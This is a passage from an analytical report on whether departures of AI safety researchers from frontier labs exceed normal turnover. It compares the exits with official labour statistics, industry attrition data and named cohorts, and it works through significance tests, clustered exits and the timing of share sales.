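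Other datasets sort AI workers by technical skill. *Talent In, Talent Out*, a study by the European policy institute interface, used Revelio Labs data from September 2025 to distinguish AI researchers and engineers from software specialists and people who are merely familiar with AI, but it has no category for safety. ETO's *Private-Sector AI Indicators*, a public dataset on companies' AI activity, has no yearly workforce counts, so it can't be used to calculate turnover for any group.

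A second source can fill some of the gaps in professional profiles. *Some are observed, all leave traces* (2023) supplemented the LinkedIn profiles of senior French civil servants with appointments published in the French government's official journal. Labs have no equivalent, but people who wrote a lab's safety papers often list their employer on later papers, which could reveal some moves missing from their profiles.

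## Ordinary turnover in technology companies and research labs

Normal turnover varies widely between types of employer. US workplaces in the information sector, which includes software publishers, recorded departures equal to 34% of their staff in 2025, but engineers at a dozen of the largest technology companies appear to leave at only about 9% a year. Whether a lab's turnover looks high therefore depends on the comparison group. If a lab lost 20% of its safety staff in a year, that would be about double the rate for those engineers but well below the rate for the information sector.

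### Official US statistics

The March 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) gives 2025 averages from the government's monthly survey of employers. Two of the survey's sectors come closest to AI labs. The information sector covers software and internet companies, but also film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies. The professional and business services sector covers research companies, law firms and computer consultancies, but also temp agencies, cleaners and security guards.

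| 2025 | Average monthly rate | Yearly rate (monthly × 12) | Share of a fixed cohort leaving within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, all separations | 2.8% | 34% | 29% |
| Information, quits only | 1.3% | 16% | 15% |
| Professional and business services, all separations | 4.6% | 55% | 43% |
| Professional and business services, quits only | 2.3% | 28% | 24% |

The information sector's 34% represents 962,000 separations from about 2.9 million jobs. The last column compounds the monthly rate *m* instead of multiplying it by 12:

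share of a cohort leaving within a year = 1 − (1 − m)^12

With *m* at 2.8%, 29% of the cohort would have left after a year. The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave in any month, but some jobs turn over several times a year while others last for decades, so the true share who leave is probably below 29%. The third column is the right comparison for a lab's exits divided by its average headcount, and the last column is the right one for a group of named people.

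In 2025, the information sector had 437,000 quits, 447,000 layoffs and discharges, and 79,000 other separations, so quits made up less than half of the total. For a list of safety researchers who resigned, the 16% quit rate is therefore a better comparison than the 34% total separation rate, which also counts people who didn't resign.

The normal turnover rate also depends on the year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average quits rates by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted* shows quits in the information sector falling from 1.8% a month in 2021 to 1.3% in 2025, or from about 22% a year to 16%. Total separations fell much less, from 3.1% a month to 2.8%, because layoffs rose as quits declined. The comparable rate for the OpenAI resignations of 2024 is that year's quit rate of 1.5% a month, or 18% a year.

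More recent monthly figures are available, but they vary a lot. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 3.4% of staff in the information sector and 4.2% in professional and business services left their jobs in September 2026. The rate in the information sector was 2.3% a year earlier. Multiplied by twelve, that sector's monthly rates would be annual turnover of 28% in 2025 and 41% in 2026.

Much of that movement could be sampling error, since the survey covers only about 21,000 workplaces across the whole economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quits estimated rate and level changes between May 2025 and May 2026* (2026) reports that the monthly quits rate in the information sector fell by 0.3 percentage points, but a change had to reach 0.6 points to be statistically significant. A monthly difference of 0.6 points is about seven points over a year. The averages for 2025 are therefore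 a safer base rate than any single month, including the newest.

Turnover varies greatly with the size of the workplace. In July 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put monthly separations at 1.7% for private workplaces with at least 5,000 employees and 3.2% for those with 1,000 to 4,999, or about 20% and 38% a year. Quits alone came to 12% and 19% a year. These figures cover every private industry, and they classify people by the size of their workplace, not of their company. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in early 2026, so it would have belonged in the smaller class even if they had all worked in one building. Hiring 500 more people there would have moved it into the larger class and cut its benchmark by almost half, without making its existing staff any more likely to stay.

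### Engineers at large technology companies

SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), published in June, puts attrition at about 9% for engineers and about 13% for sales and design staff at 12 companies: Alphabet, Meta, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Netflix, Nvidia, Tesla, Uber, Airbnb, Block and Stripe. The venture capital firm used the same database of online profiles as in its earlier work on AI labs.

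SignalFire doesn't state what period its rates cover or how it calculates them. They are probably yearly, since a monthly rate of 9% would mean losing about two-thirds of a group of engineers within a year. It is also unclear whether the figures include layoffs, but they probably do, because SignalFire follows them immediately with the engineers' share of recent layoffs at companies such as Block.

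The 9% rate is below the official quits rate of 16% for the information sector. This may be partly because profiles miss some exits, and because the official figure covers telephone sales staff and film crews as well as engineers. It is harder to explain why the 9% is also below the rates implied by SignalFire's own 2025 retention figures, which range from 11% a year at Anthropic to 20% at Meta. Both studies include Meta, so comparing AI labs with older companies can't fully explain the difference.

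A likely explanation is that the 2025 study followed recent hires, while the 2026 figures appear to cover all employees. New employees are probably more likely to leave than established ones, because some find that the job doesn't suit them and employers dismiss others who turn out to be unsuitable. Most of these people are gone within a few years. SignalFire doesn't break down attrition by length of service, so its data can't confirm this explanation.

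To see how large the effect could be, consider an invented example in which, at every company, 20% of employees in their first two years leave each year, compared with 6% of everyone else.

| | Established company | Fast-growing lab |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in their first two years | 20% | 70% |
| Attrition among them | 20% | 20% |
| Attrition among everyone else | 6% | 6% |
| Overall attrition | 9% | 16% |

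The lab's rate is nearly twice as high, even though someone with the same length of service is equally likely to leave either employer. Real labs may have an even larger share of new staff. If headcount doubles every year, at least three-quarters of employees have been there for less than two years. By contrast, SignalFire found that large technology companies' hiring over the previous year was 25% below its 2019 level, and that their hiring of new graduates was down by about 65%.

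The two studies also cover different groups of people. The retention figures include staff in all jobs who were hired between 2021 and early 2023, many of whom were in their first two years during the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023. In the 2026 data, sales and design staff left more often than engineers, so including other occupations would probably raise a company's overall rate. A whole lab's rate could likewise be too high a benchmark for its researchers, because labs now employ many people in other jobs. In SignalFire's data, 9.2% of staff at six AI labs worked in human resources or recruiting.

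But 9% may be too low for safety researchers, who get more job offers than a typical engineer. SignalFire found that since ChatGPT launched in 2022, research engineers' share of engineering jobs has grown by 28% and machine-learning engineers' share by 39%. Many safety researchers could do either job. Stock may lower turnover at the labs, though, because employees who expect their lab to go public have a reason to delay leaving, which engineers at Apple or Microsoft don't have.

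### Universities, institutes and national laboratories

The official tables don't list research organisations separately, though these might seem a better match for frontier AI labs than technology companies. Private research companies are counted in professional and business services, which also includes temp agencies. Contractors run most of the US national laboratories, so most of the scientists there are not federal employees and don't appear in the figures for government.

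The nearest substitutes are the lines for education and the federal government, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in the same way:

| 2025 | All separations, monthly × 12 | Quits, monthly × 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Private educational services | 26% | 17% |
| State and local government education | 17% | 10% |
| Federal government | 22% | 10% |

The first two rows include universities, but they cover far more schoolteachers than researchers. The federal figure comes from an abnormal year. In September 2025, 137,000 people left the federal payroll, or 4.7% of the workforce, compared with 1.1% in September 2026. The federal separations rate for 2024 was only 13%.

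Even a good turnover figure for research institutes would be hard to compare with one for frontier labs, because many junior scientists at institutes work on fixed-term contracts. If every researcher at an institute had a five-year contract, a fifth of them would leave each year even if nobody resigned. The Bureau would count most of those departures as layoffs and discharges, since that category includes the termination of short-term employees. Staff at frontier labs mostly have permanent jobs, so the institute's quit rate would be a better comparison than its total turnover.

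### The AlphaFold2 authors

Corporate research labs are the closest match of all, and one well-known group of researchers gives a rate for such a lab. In July 2021, Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Of 29 named authors, 13 had left DeepMind by August 2026, according to Zeki Data's figures as reported by Nolan. That leaves 16 of 29 after about 5.1 years:

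yearly attrition rate = 1 − (16 ÷ 29)^(1/5.1) = 11%

The published paper lists 34 authors, so Zeki must have left some out. If all 34 are counted, the same 13 exits would give a departure rate of 9% a year, but at least one of the 34 worked at a university and so could not have left DeepMind.

Several of the exits were also very recent. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed. As of May 2026, at most ten of the 29 had left, or about 8% a year, which is a quarter lower than the rate with those three included.

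Turnover figures may also count internal moves as departures. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* describes how the lab dissolved the team after the system had largely done what it was built to do. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors over the preceding year, some to work related to its Gemini models and some to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet also owns. If Zeki counted any moves to Isomorphic among the 13 departures, the authors' attrition from Alphabet was below 11%.

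The closure of the protein-folding team makes the AlphaFold2 group less typical of staff whose teams stayed intact, but a useful comparison for safety teams that their labs dissolved. The protein-folding team lost people too, so some exits from OpenAI's Superalignment team were to be expected after it closed. The comparison isn't exact, because the AlphaFold2 figure covers five years, most of them before the protein-folding team dissolved.

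Fame probably raised the AlphaFold2 authors' attrition, because rival labs and investors compete harder for people with a Nobel-winning project on their record than for the average safety researcher. Even so, the AlphaFold2 authors left at a far lower rate than the 29 OpenAI authors that the newsletter Obsolete followed, about 30% of whom left each year. The OpenAI group is a poor baseline for judging safety staff turnover, because it included several people who worked on safety or policy.

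### Founders

Journalists often cite founders' departures as a sign of how quickly people leave AI companies. After John Schulman left OpenAI in August 2024, The Information's *The AI Founder Exodus* reported that only three of the company's 11 founding members still worked there. xAI had 12 founders, including Elon Musk, and the departures of Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba in February 2026 meant that half of them had left.

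| Founders | Period | Left | Yearly attrition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 to August 2024 | 8 of 11 | 14% |
| xAI, excluding Musk | July 2023 to early February 2026 | 6 of 11 | 26% |
| xAI, excluding Musk | July 2023 to mid-March 2026 | 9 of 11 | 47% |

Three of OpenAI's 11 co-founders remained after almost nine years. That is a departure rate of 14% a year, lower than the official quits rate for the information sector. If those three were all still at OpenAI in December 2026, the rate over the full 11 years would fall to 11%.

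xAI's rate nearly doubled in about five weeks, when three more founders left. With so few people, the result depends heavily on the day the count stops, and reporters tend to count founders just after one of them has left.

Unlike other employees, founders usually own large stakes in the company, so they may not need the salary. They can disagree with one another over who controls the company, and many have shown that they prefer starting companies to working for them. Investors will back them when they leave. Famous researchers who aren't founders have some of the same options. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to start a company that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, according to Nolan.

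A founder can also step back without leaving. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

Counts of founder departures have the advantage of being nearly complete, because the founders are publicly known and the press reports almost every departure. These counts might serve as a rough comparison for the heads of safety teams, who are also few and well known, but they are little help in judging turnover among the researchers who work for them.

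### Why tenure misleads in a growing company

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in 2026, remarked that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving staff. The company's growth can explain most of this, so his remark is not strong evidence of very high turnover.

In spring 2023, three and a half years before Robinson left, OpenAI had perhaps 450 employees. By early 2026 it had about 4,500. If none of the 450 had left, they would have made up 10% of the workforce. If 20% of them had left each year, about 200 would have remained, or 5%. Robinson would have been among the longest-serving tenth in both cases, so his remark would have been true.

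The same problem affects median tenure, the length of service that half the staff exceed. Suppose a company's headcount grows by a fraction *g* every year, and everyone has the same yearly chance *a* of leaving. After *t* years, the original staff have shrunk to (1 − *a*)^t of their number while the whole company has grown by a factor of (1 + *g*)^t. The median tenure is the value of *t* at which the original staff make up exactly half of the company:

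median tenure in years = ln 2 ÷ [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 − a)]

The growth rates below, apart from zero, are Zeki's estimates for technical staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The attrition rates are invented.

| Yearly growth | Median tenure with no exits | With 10% attrition | With 20% attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No fixed value | 79 months | 37 months |
| 27% (DeepMind) | 35 months | 24 months | 18 months |
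| 97% (OpenAI) | 12 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 152% (Anthropic) | 9 months | 8 months | 7 months |

Median tenure doesn't show whether attrition is low or high at a lab growing as fast as Anthropic. Doubling attrition from 10% to 20% cuts median tenure by more than three years in a company that isn't growing, but by only about a month at Anthropic's growth rate. Paul Kedrosky's estimate of roughly nine months for Anthropic matches what the formula gives if nobody ever left, but that estimate and the growth rate are both too rough to conclude that nobody did.

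Tenure is more useful for choosing a base rate. If most of a lab's safety staff joined in the past two years, their departure rate should be compared with that of recent hires elsewhere, not engineers who have spent a decade at Microsoft.

### Candidate base rates

The most suitable comparison rates for safety researchers, most of whom do technical work and joined recently, run from about 9% to 20% a year. The lower end comes from engineers at established companies and the upper end from recent hires at Meta. The AlphaFold2 authors, at 11%, are near the bottom of that range. Total separation rates for the two sectors in the official statistics are much higher, but they include many layoffs and many jobs unlike AI research.

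| Population | Period | Definition | Yearly rate | Comparison it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US information sector | 2025 | All separations ÷ average employment | 34% | All exits from a whole lab, including layoffs |
| US information sector | 2025 | Quits ÷ average employment | 16% | Resignations from a whole lab |
| US professional and business services | 2025 | All separations; quits | 55%; 28% | Few, because of the temp agencies |
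| Private workplaces with 5,000 or more staff | July 2026 | All separations; quits (one month × 12) | 20%; 12% | A rough check for the largest employers |
| US private educational services | 2025 | Quits ÷ average employment | 17% | A rough check for academic employers |
| Engineers at 12 large technology companies | Published June 2026; period not stated | Attrition in profile data | About 9% | Established technical staff, also measured from profiles |
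| Sales and design staff at the same companies | Published June 2026; period not stated | Attrition in profile data | About 13% | A lab's non-technical staff |
| Recent hires at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | Hired 2021 to early 2023 | Two-year retention, converted | 11% to 20% | Safety staff in their first two years |
| AlphaFold2 authors | July 2021 to August 2026 | Named cohort; exits from DeepMind | 11% | Authors of a lab's safety papers, or members of a dissolved team |
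| OpenAI founders | December 2015 to August 2024 | Named cohort; exits from OpenAI | 14% | Heads of safety teams, with caution |
| xAI founders, excluding Musk | July 2023 to mid-March 2026 | Named cohort; exits from xAI | 47% | Leaders of a lab in upheaval, not ordinary turnover |

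## Safety staff exits compared with base rates

In 2024, OpenAI's AGI safety staff left at nearly four times the company's usual turnover rate, and chance does not explain the gap well. Outsiders don't have the counts needed to run the same test on any lab for 2026. Unless a source is named, the calculations below are original and combine published departure counts with base rates from comparable employers.

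### OpenAI's AGI safety staff in 2024

The figures that Daniel Kokotajlo gave Goldman imply that 14 of about 30 people left in roughly eight months. SignalFire's retention data imply that about 18% of OpenAI's fairly new staff leave each year. At that pace, the share of a group that would leave in eight months is

1 − (1 − 0.18)^(8/12) = 12.4%

If each person in a group of 30 independently had a 12.4% chance of leaving, an average of 3.7 would leave, and the chance of 14 or more leaving would be about 1 in 240,000.

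OpenAI's own rate is only one possible benchmark. Engineers at large technology companies leave at about 9% a year, according to SignalFire (2026), and the AlphaFold2 paper's authors left DeepMind at about 11% a year. The 2023 paper that introduced Meta's language model Llama had 14 authors, and only three still worked at Meta in August 2025, as Jackson reported. Losing 11 of 14 people in about two and a half years is a much higher rate, 46% a year.

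| Yearly base rate | Comparison group | Expected exits from 30 people in eight months | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Engineers at large technology companies | 1.8 | Less than one in a million |
| 11% | AlphaFold2 authors | 2.2 | Less than one in a million |
| 18% | Recent hires at OpenAI | 3.7 | One in 240,000 |
| 20% | Recent hires at Meta | 4.1 | One in 67,000 |
| 29% | US information sector, including layoffs | 6.1 | One in 900 |
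| 46% | Llama authors | 10.1 | One in ten |

Building Llama wasn't safety work, so the last row shows that other research teams at frontier labs can shrink almost as fast as OpenAI's AGI safety group did. But the Llama authors are an extreme case. Jackson mentioned their departures as an example of a company struggling to keep its staff, and few reporters would have written about a paper whose authors had mostly stayed.

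Fourteen exits also give only a rough estimate of how likely people in the group were to leave. With the same underlying chance, the number could easily have been 11 or 17. The 95% interval, the range of chances reasonably consistent with the result, is 28% to 66% over the eight months, or 39% to 80% over a year. Even 39% is about twice the 18% base rate. The interval covers only random variation, not possible mistakes in Kokotajlo's numbers.

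### How far the numbers would have to move

The inputs are uncertain, so the table shows how far each one would have to change, with the others held fixed, for 14 exits to be unsurprising. The third column gives the value at which 14 or more exits would have a one in 20 chance, a common cut-off for calling a result surprising. The last column gives the value at which the base rate predicts exactly 14 exits.

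| Input | Value used | One in 20 chance | No excess at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 8 months | 22 months | 38 months |
| People in the group | 30 | 71 | 113 |
| Yearly base rate | 18% | 42% | 61% |

None of the values in the third column is very plausible. Kokotajlo spoke in August about departures during 2024, so the period can't have been much longer than eight months. For the group to have had 71 people, 41 more people would have to have been working on AGI safety, and none of them could have left. A base rate of 42% is more than twice the rate SignalFire found for any lab it studied.

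Several small errors in the same direction could together make the exits consistent with normal turnover, though no single one would. Suppose 12 people left instead of 14, the group had 40 members, the exits took a full year, and the right base rate is 20% a year. The expected number of exits is then eight, and 12 or more would happen by chance about one time in 11. Each of these changes is possible on its own, although the longer period would require nobody in the group to have left during the last four months of 2023. All four are needed, because undoing any one of them brings the chance back below one in 20.

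The 18% base rate could also be too high, which would skew the comparison in OpenAI's favor. Sherwood News' count of exits among the OpenAI employees who signed the November 2023 staff letter implies that only about 7% left per year. At that rate, the AGI safety group would have lost one or two people in eight months.

### The staff-letter tally

The tally based on the same letter compares two groups of people at OpenAI over the same ten months, so industry-wide competition for AI researchers or a bad year at the company would affect both groups. Of the 68 people whose names were missing from the last leaked copy, 19 (27.9%) left, compared with 37 (5.3%) of the 702 who had signed by then.

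If everyone had been equally likely to leave, about five of the 56 exits would have come from the 68, and the chance of 19 or more would have been less than one in a million. The more serious worry is that the compiler missed exits among the people who signed.

The tally looks low. At an annual turnover rate of 18%, OpenAI would lose about 15% of its staff in ten months, or 117 of 770 people. The compiler found 56, about half that number. Either the compiler missed around 61 exits, or OpenAI's turnover was unusually low that year. The search for Sherwood News found a similar total, which suggests that turnover was low, unless both searches missed the same people.

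| Missed exits, all among the 702 signatories | Share of signatories who left | Share of the 68 who left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 28% |
| 61 (enough to match the 18% yearly rate) | 14% | 28% |
| About 90 | 18% | 28% |
| 159 | 28% | 28% |

If the compiler had missed 61 exits among the signatories, the 68 would still have left at twice the signatories' rate. The difference stops being statistically significant at about 90 missed exits and disappears at 159, which would mean the compiler had found fewer than one in five of the signatories who left.

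This comparison groups people by when they signed, not by what they worked on, so it doesn't directly test whether safety staff left faster. The tally can be rearranged to test this. Nineteen of the 56 exits, or 34%, were people in or near the Superalignment team. If that group had been leaving at the same rate as everyone else, it would also have made up 34% of the staff, or 261 people. If the 61 missing exits are added and none of those people worked on safety, the figure falls to 125.

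Nobody published the group's actual size, but it was probably much closer to 40 than to 125, because Superalignment itself had fewer than 30 people shortly before it closed. If the group had 40 people, the gap in exit rates would disappear only if the compiler had missed about 310 exits elsewhere in the company, equal to two-fifths of its staff. A looser definition of "near" makes the group larger and the gap smaller. With a group of 80, 127 missed exits would be enough to erase it.

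The definition of "near" could also have exaggerated the gap. The compiler decided who was close to Superalignment after learning who had left, and is more likely to have looked into the connections of leavers than of people who stayed. Leaving out three borderline cases reduces the 19 exits to 16 and the 125 people to 105, but 105 is still far more people than the team and its collaborators are likely to have included.

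### How many exits to expect in 2026

The only widely cited industry-wide count of safety staff is Parmy Olson's total of roughly 373 at four labs, as Mentat summarised it. Olson (2026) called it "a rough estimate" in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. At base rates of 11% to 18%, the four labs would lose between 41 and 67 safety staff a year through normal turnover, or one every five to nine days.

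| Lab | Safety staff | Expected exits a year at 11% | At 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 | 22 | 36 |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | About 170 | 19 | 31 |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | Less than one | Less than one |
| All four | About 373 | 41 | 67 |

If safety staff left at random times, two or more would leave in the same week 10 to 19 times a year, and three or more would do so 2 to 7 times a year.

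Only two or three of the people who left AI labs in early February 2026 had safety jobs, and that many safety exits in a week or two is ordinary. Tech Brew (2026) acknowledged that turnover at big technology companies "isn't abnormal" but argued that so many prominent exits in a short time "point to a bigger ethical problem". The number of resignations isn't evidence of such a problem, though the resignation letters may be.

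In another cluster, in September, Jacob Coxon, Joe Benton and Josh Engels left within days of each other. *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (Liu, 2026) described their departures as a signal that deserved attention. Coxon worked on pretraining, so two of the three were safety exits, compared with about one expected in a typical week.

None of this shows that turnover among safety staff was normal in 2026, because we don't know what share of exits the press reported. The press reports described earlier covered about 14 people who left safety jobs that year, including three whom OpenAI dismissed in October. If the press reported half of all such exits, about 28 people left, which is fewer than either base rate predicts. If it reported a tenth, about 140 left, which is more than a third of the labs' safety staff.

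The expected number of exits also depends on whom Olson counted. Stephen McAleese used a narrower definition and estimated a total of 105 full-time equivalents at the same labs in 2025. If each is one person, the labs would be expected to lose only 12 to 19 people a year. The 14 known exits would then be close to the expected total, but several of them, such as OpenAI's head of ethics, would probably not fit McAleese's definition.

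### Exits that cause one another

The chances above assume that people decide to leave independently, but often they don't. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le all left Google to launch a startup called Discovery Loop, Nolan reported. An attrition rate counts this as four exits, even though the four may have made a single joint decision. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that researchers who leave DeepMind to start companies have been "bringing some of their friends with them".

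Mira Murati was also reportedly trying to recruit OpenAI employees for her next venture just after she left as the company's chief technology officer (Fortune, 2024). In January 2026, three top executives abruptly left the company she founded, Thinking Machines Lab, and OpenAI quickly hired them. Two more employees were expected to follow, according to *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026).

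Suppose the 30 people at OpenAI, again with the 18% base rate, leave in fixed groups, so that either everyone in a group leaves or nobody does.

| How people leave | Expected exits in eight months | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3.7 | One in 240,000 |
| In pairs | 3.7 | One in 860 |
| In groups of five | 3.7 | One in 35 |

If staff leave in fixed groups rather than independently, the expected number of exits doesn't change, but large losses become far more common. Staff don't actually leave in fixed groups, and Kokotajlo thought his colleagues were giving up individually. But the closure of Superalignment affected most of them in the same week, so their decisions had a shared cause whether or not they discussed leaving.

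When exits share a cause, a high number is less surprising, but the excess is still real. If closing the team led ten extra people to leave, OpenAI still lost ten extra people. However, when exits depend on one another, a high number is weaker evidence of a cause beyond bad luck and ordinary turnover. One employee who left to found a company and recruited colleagues could produce the same cluster.

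Management can also dismiss several people at once. The October 2026 dismissals, covered in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, added several exits to the count and may have resulted from a single decision. Three exits are about what a safety staff of 200 at OpenAI would lose in an average month at 18% annual turnover.

Public events can push people at different labs in the same direction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the heads of frontier labs also called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's post of 9 September. A month later, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) published an appeal to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many had followed that advice, counting each exit as separate evidence would greatly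 overstate how much could be learned from them.

### Recruiters looking for the same specialists

Safety researchers are scarce, and the labs compete for them. Brandom wrote that Anthropic was continuing to "pull alignment researchers away from OpenAI". Outside organisations can also draw researchers away from the labs. Benton and Engels left Anthropic and DeepMind at almost the same time, and both joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Liu reports that Engels had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

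Strong demand for one kind of researcher raises their turnover above the rate for engineers in general, whatever they think of their employer. At least three of the people who left OpenAI in 2024, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Steven Bills, went to Anthropic. If all three are among Kokotajlo's 14 departures, excluding them leaves 11. The chance of 11 or more exits at the 18% rate is still about one in 1,700. This test is strict because the base rate still includes people who moved to competitors.

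A move to a rival can be partly or wholly about safety. A researcher can choose Anthropic because its offer is better, because its safety work looks more serious, or both.

Clusters like these also occur outside safety work. Axios described a "flurry of departures" across the major labs in one week of June 2026, when Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced two days apart that they were leaving DeepMind for competitors. Neither was known mainly for safety work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists money, computing power and influence over what gets built among the reasons for such moves, and describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem that hires from one small pool of researchers. A good base rate for safety researchers would be the turnover rate of other scarce specialists in that pool, such as people who train frontier models, but nobody has published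 one.

### Periods chosen because people left

A cluster of departures looks more unusual when a report leaves out the quiet periods around it. If ten safety teams each have 30 people, a base rate of 18% and every vacancy filled, a particular team has a 1.6% chance of losing four or more people in any given two months. But the ten teams have 60 two-month periods between them in a year, and the chance of a loss that large in at least one of them is 61%.

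Someone who noticed that team and started counting could report a yearly departure rate of 58%, close to the rate for OpenAI's AGI safety group, even though the real rate for all ten teams would still be 18%.

Kokotajlo's figures are subject to some selection bias, because no one would have asked for an estimate if the team had stayed intact. This bias alone can't account for the result. If people left independently, and someone examined 1,000 combinations of team and period and picked the worst, the chance of finding one as extreme as OpenAI's would be only 0.4%.

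The two problems are much worse together. If people leave in groups of five, one team has a one in 35 chance of a loss this large. Someone who picks the worst of 20 such teams has a 44% chance of finding one. So the case that OpenAI's losses exceeded normal turnover depends less on the tiny probability in the first calculation than on how closely its 14 exits were linked.

Fixing the team and the dates in advance takes this choice away from the observer. A researcher who wants to study a past cluster can do nearly as well by counting exits at every lab over the same calendar year, including labs that nobody wrote about.

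### Share sales, vesting and short tenure

Most employees of private companies can sell their shares only when the company arranges it. Those who want to leave may wait for a sale before leaving, so exits that would have been spread over a year can bunch together afterwards.

The OpenAI departures followed a planned share sale. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor, November 2023) reported that the sale was in its final stages and could be completed as early as the following month. If everyone in the AGI safety group who would normally have left in the second half of 2023 had waited for the sale and left in early 2024, the expected number of exits would rise by about three, to between six and seven. That would explain some of the excess but leave more than half of the 14 exits unexplained.

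Later share sales gave people other reasons to time an exit. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reports that roughly 400 current and former employees could take part in a sale to SoftBank in December 2024. Because former staff were included, some people could leave first and still sell. Fortune (2025) reported that a sale planned for 2025 was open to current and former employees with at least two years at the company. That rule gives someone with 20 months' service a good reason to stay another four. SignalFire measures retention at the end of the second year, so a group could look stable in its data just before many of its members leave.

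In August 2026, Calcalist reported another OpenAI share sale alongside a wave of senior departures. This doesn't show that one caused the other, but a count of exits that quarter would mix people who left once they could sell their shares with people who would have left anyway.

OpenAI has also stopped making new employees work for a year before they receive any equity. Technology startups have traditionally required this wait. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* notes that it has for decades been a way to retain people, and that someone can now leave OpenAI after six months "with a considerable sum of money". The 18% base rate comes from people hired between 2021 and early 2023. If newer staff give up less money by leaving early, the right base rate for them is higher, and a given number of exits is weaker evidence of above-normal turnover.

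The base rate should also be higher for staff with short tenure, so 18% to 20% is a fairer benchmark than 9% for most safety teams. The right benchmark is less clear for OpenAI's AGI safety group, because it included cofounders, such as Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who had been at the company for more than eight years.

Comparing safety staff with other researchers hired by the same lab at about the same time would remove much of the distortion from share sales and short tenure. Both groups would be waiting for the same payouts. The comparison wouldn't remove the effect of rivals specifically recruiting safety researchers.

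### Data for a test of the labs today

Sherwood News came closest to publishing this kind of comparison. Its article on OpenAI included its own count for the signatories and Kokotajlo's estimate for the AGI safety staff, but didn't test the difference between them. The groups also overlap, since several of the safety researchers who left had signed the letter. Zeki Data's results for technical staff, as Nolan reported them, don't separate out safety researchers.

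For each of the three labs, a proper test would need the number of safety staff on a fixed date, the number of them who had left the company a year later, and the same two numbers for other technical staff. It would also need hiring dates, to compare employees who had been there for similar lengths of time. The labs have this information in their personnel records and could publish the totals without naming anyone.

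Even with perfect data, a statistical test would miss a moderate excess of exits in a small team. The next table assumes a one-year test that reports an excess only if chance alone would produce at least that many exits less than 5% of the time. The last column gives the lowest true attrition rate at which the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an excess. The table assumes that Anthropic employs half of the roughly 170 safety staff at Anthropic and DeepMind combined.

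| Group | Base rate | Expected exits | Exits needed to report an excess | True yearly attrition that the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team of 30 | 18% | 5 | 10 | 39% |
| Anthropic, if it has 85 safety staff | 11% | 9 | 15 | 21% |
| OpenAI, with 200 safety staff | 18% | 36 | 46 | 25% |

If a team of 30 lost people at one and a half times the normal rate, a statistical test would usually not detect the difference. The 2024 figures were clear enough to analyse only because the losses were so large. Following a team for several years or combining data from several labs would make excess turnover easier to detect, though combined data could hide a serious problem at one lab.

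### The excess fraction

When exits do exceed the base rate, the size of the excess can be given as a share of all exits:

excess fraction = (observed exits − expected exits) ÷ observed exits

For OpenAI in 2024, that is (14 − 3.7) ÷ 14, or 73%. About ten of the 14 exits were more than ordinary turnover would have produced. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Observed | Expected | Excess fraction |
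|---|---|---|---|
| 9% base rate | 14 | 1.8 | 87% |
| 18% base rate | 14 | 3.7 | 73% |
| 18%, plus exits delayed by the share sale | 14 | 6.5 | 54% |
| 12 exits from 40 people in a year, 20% base rate | 12 | 8 | 33% |
| 46% base rate (Llama authors) | 14 | 10.1 | 28% |

The formula for the excess fraction doesn't include people's reasons for leaving, so 73% is not the share who left because of safety. The result would be 73% whether all 14 people had resigned over safety or all 14 had left for higher salaries.

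The ten extra exits could have several causes. OpenAI closed Superalignment, the team most of these people worked on, and dismissed at least one of them, and a rival wanted to hire them. Only some of these causes are connected to safety. Someone who left because Superalignment closed might have been protesting, or might simply have lost an interesting job.

The four or so expected exits weren't necessarily routine either. A researcher who would probably have left that year for family reasons could have left earlier over a disagreement about risk. The base rate may also include safety-motivated exits, since SignalFire's figures for OpenAI cover all staff. If it does, subtracting it removes some of the departures the calculation is meant to find.

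The excess fraction can be negative. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff and lost 20 in a year when the base rate predicted 36, the fraction would be −80%. All 20 could still have resigned in protest, while an approaching share sale kept the others from leaving. Finding out how many people left over safety requires looking at what each of them said and did.

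## Evidence on why people left

Whether someone worked on safety and whether they left over safety are separate questions. Five exits from OpenAI and Anthropic cover all the combinations:

| | Gave a safety reason for leaving | No safety reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Joe Benton | Andrea Vallone |
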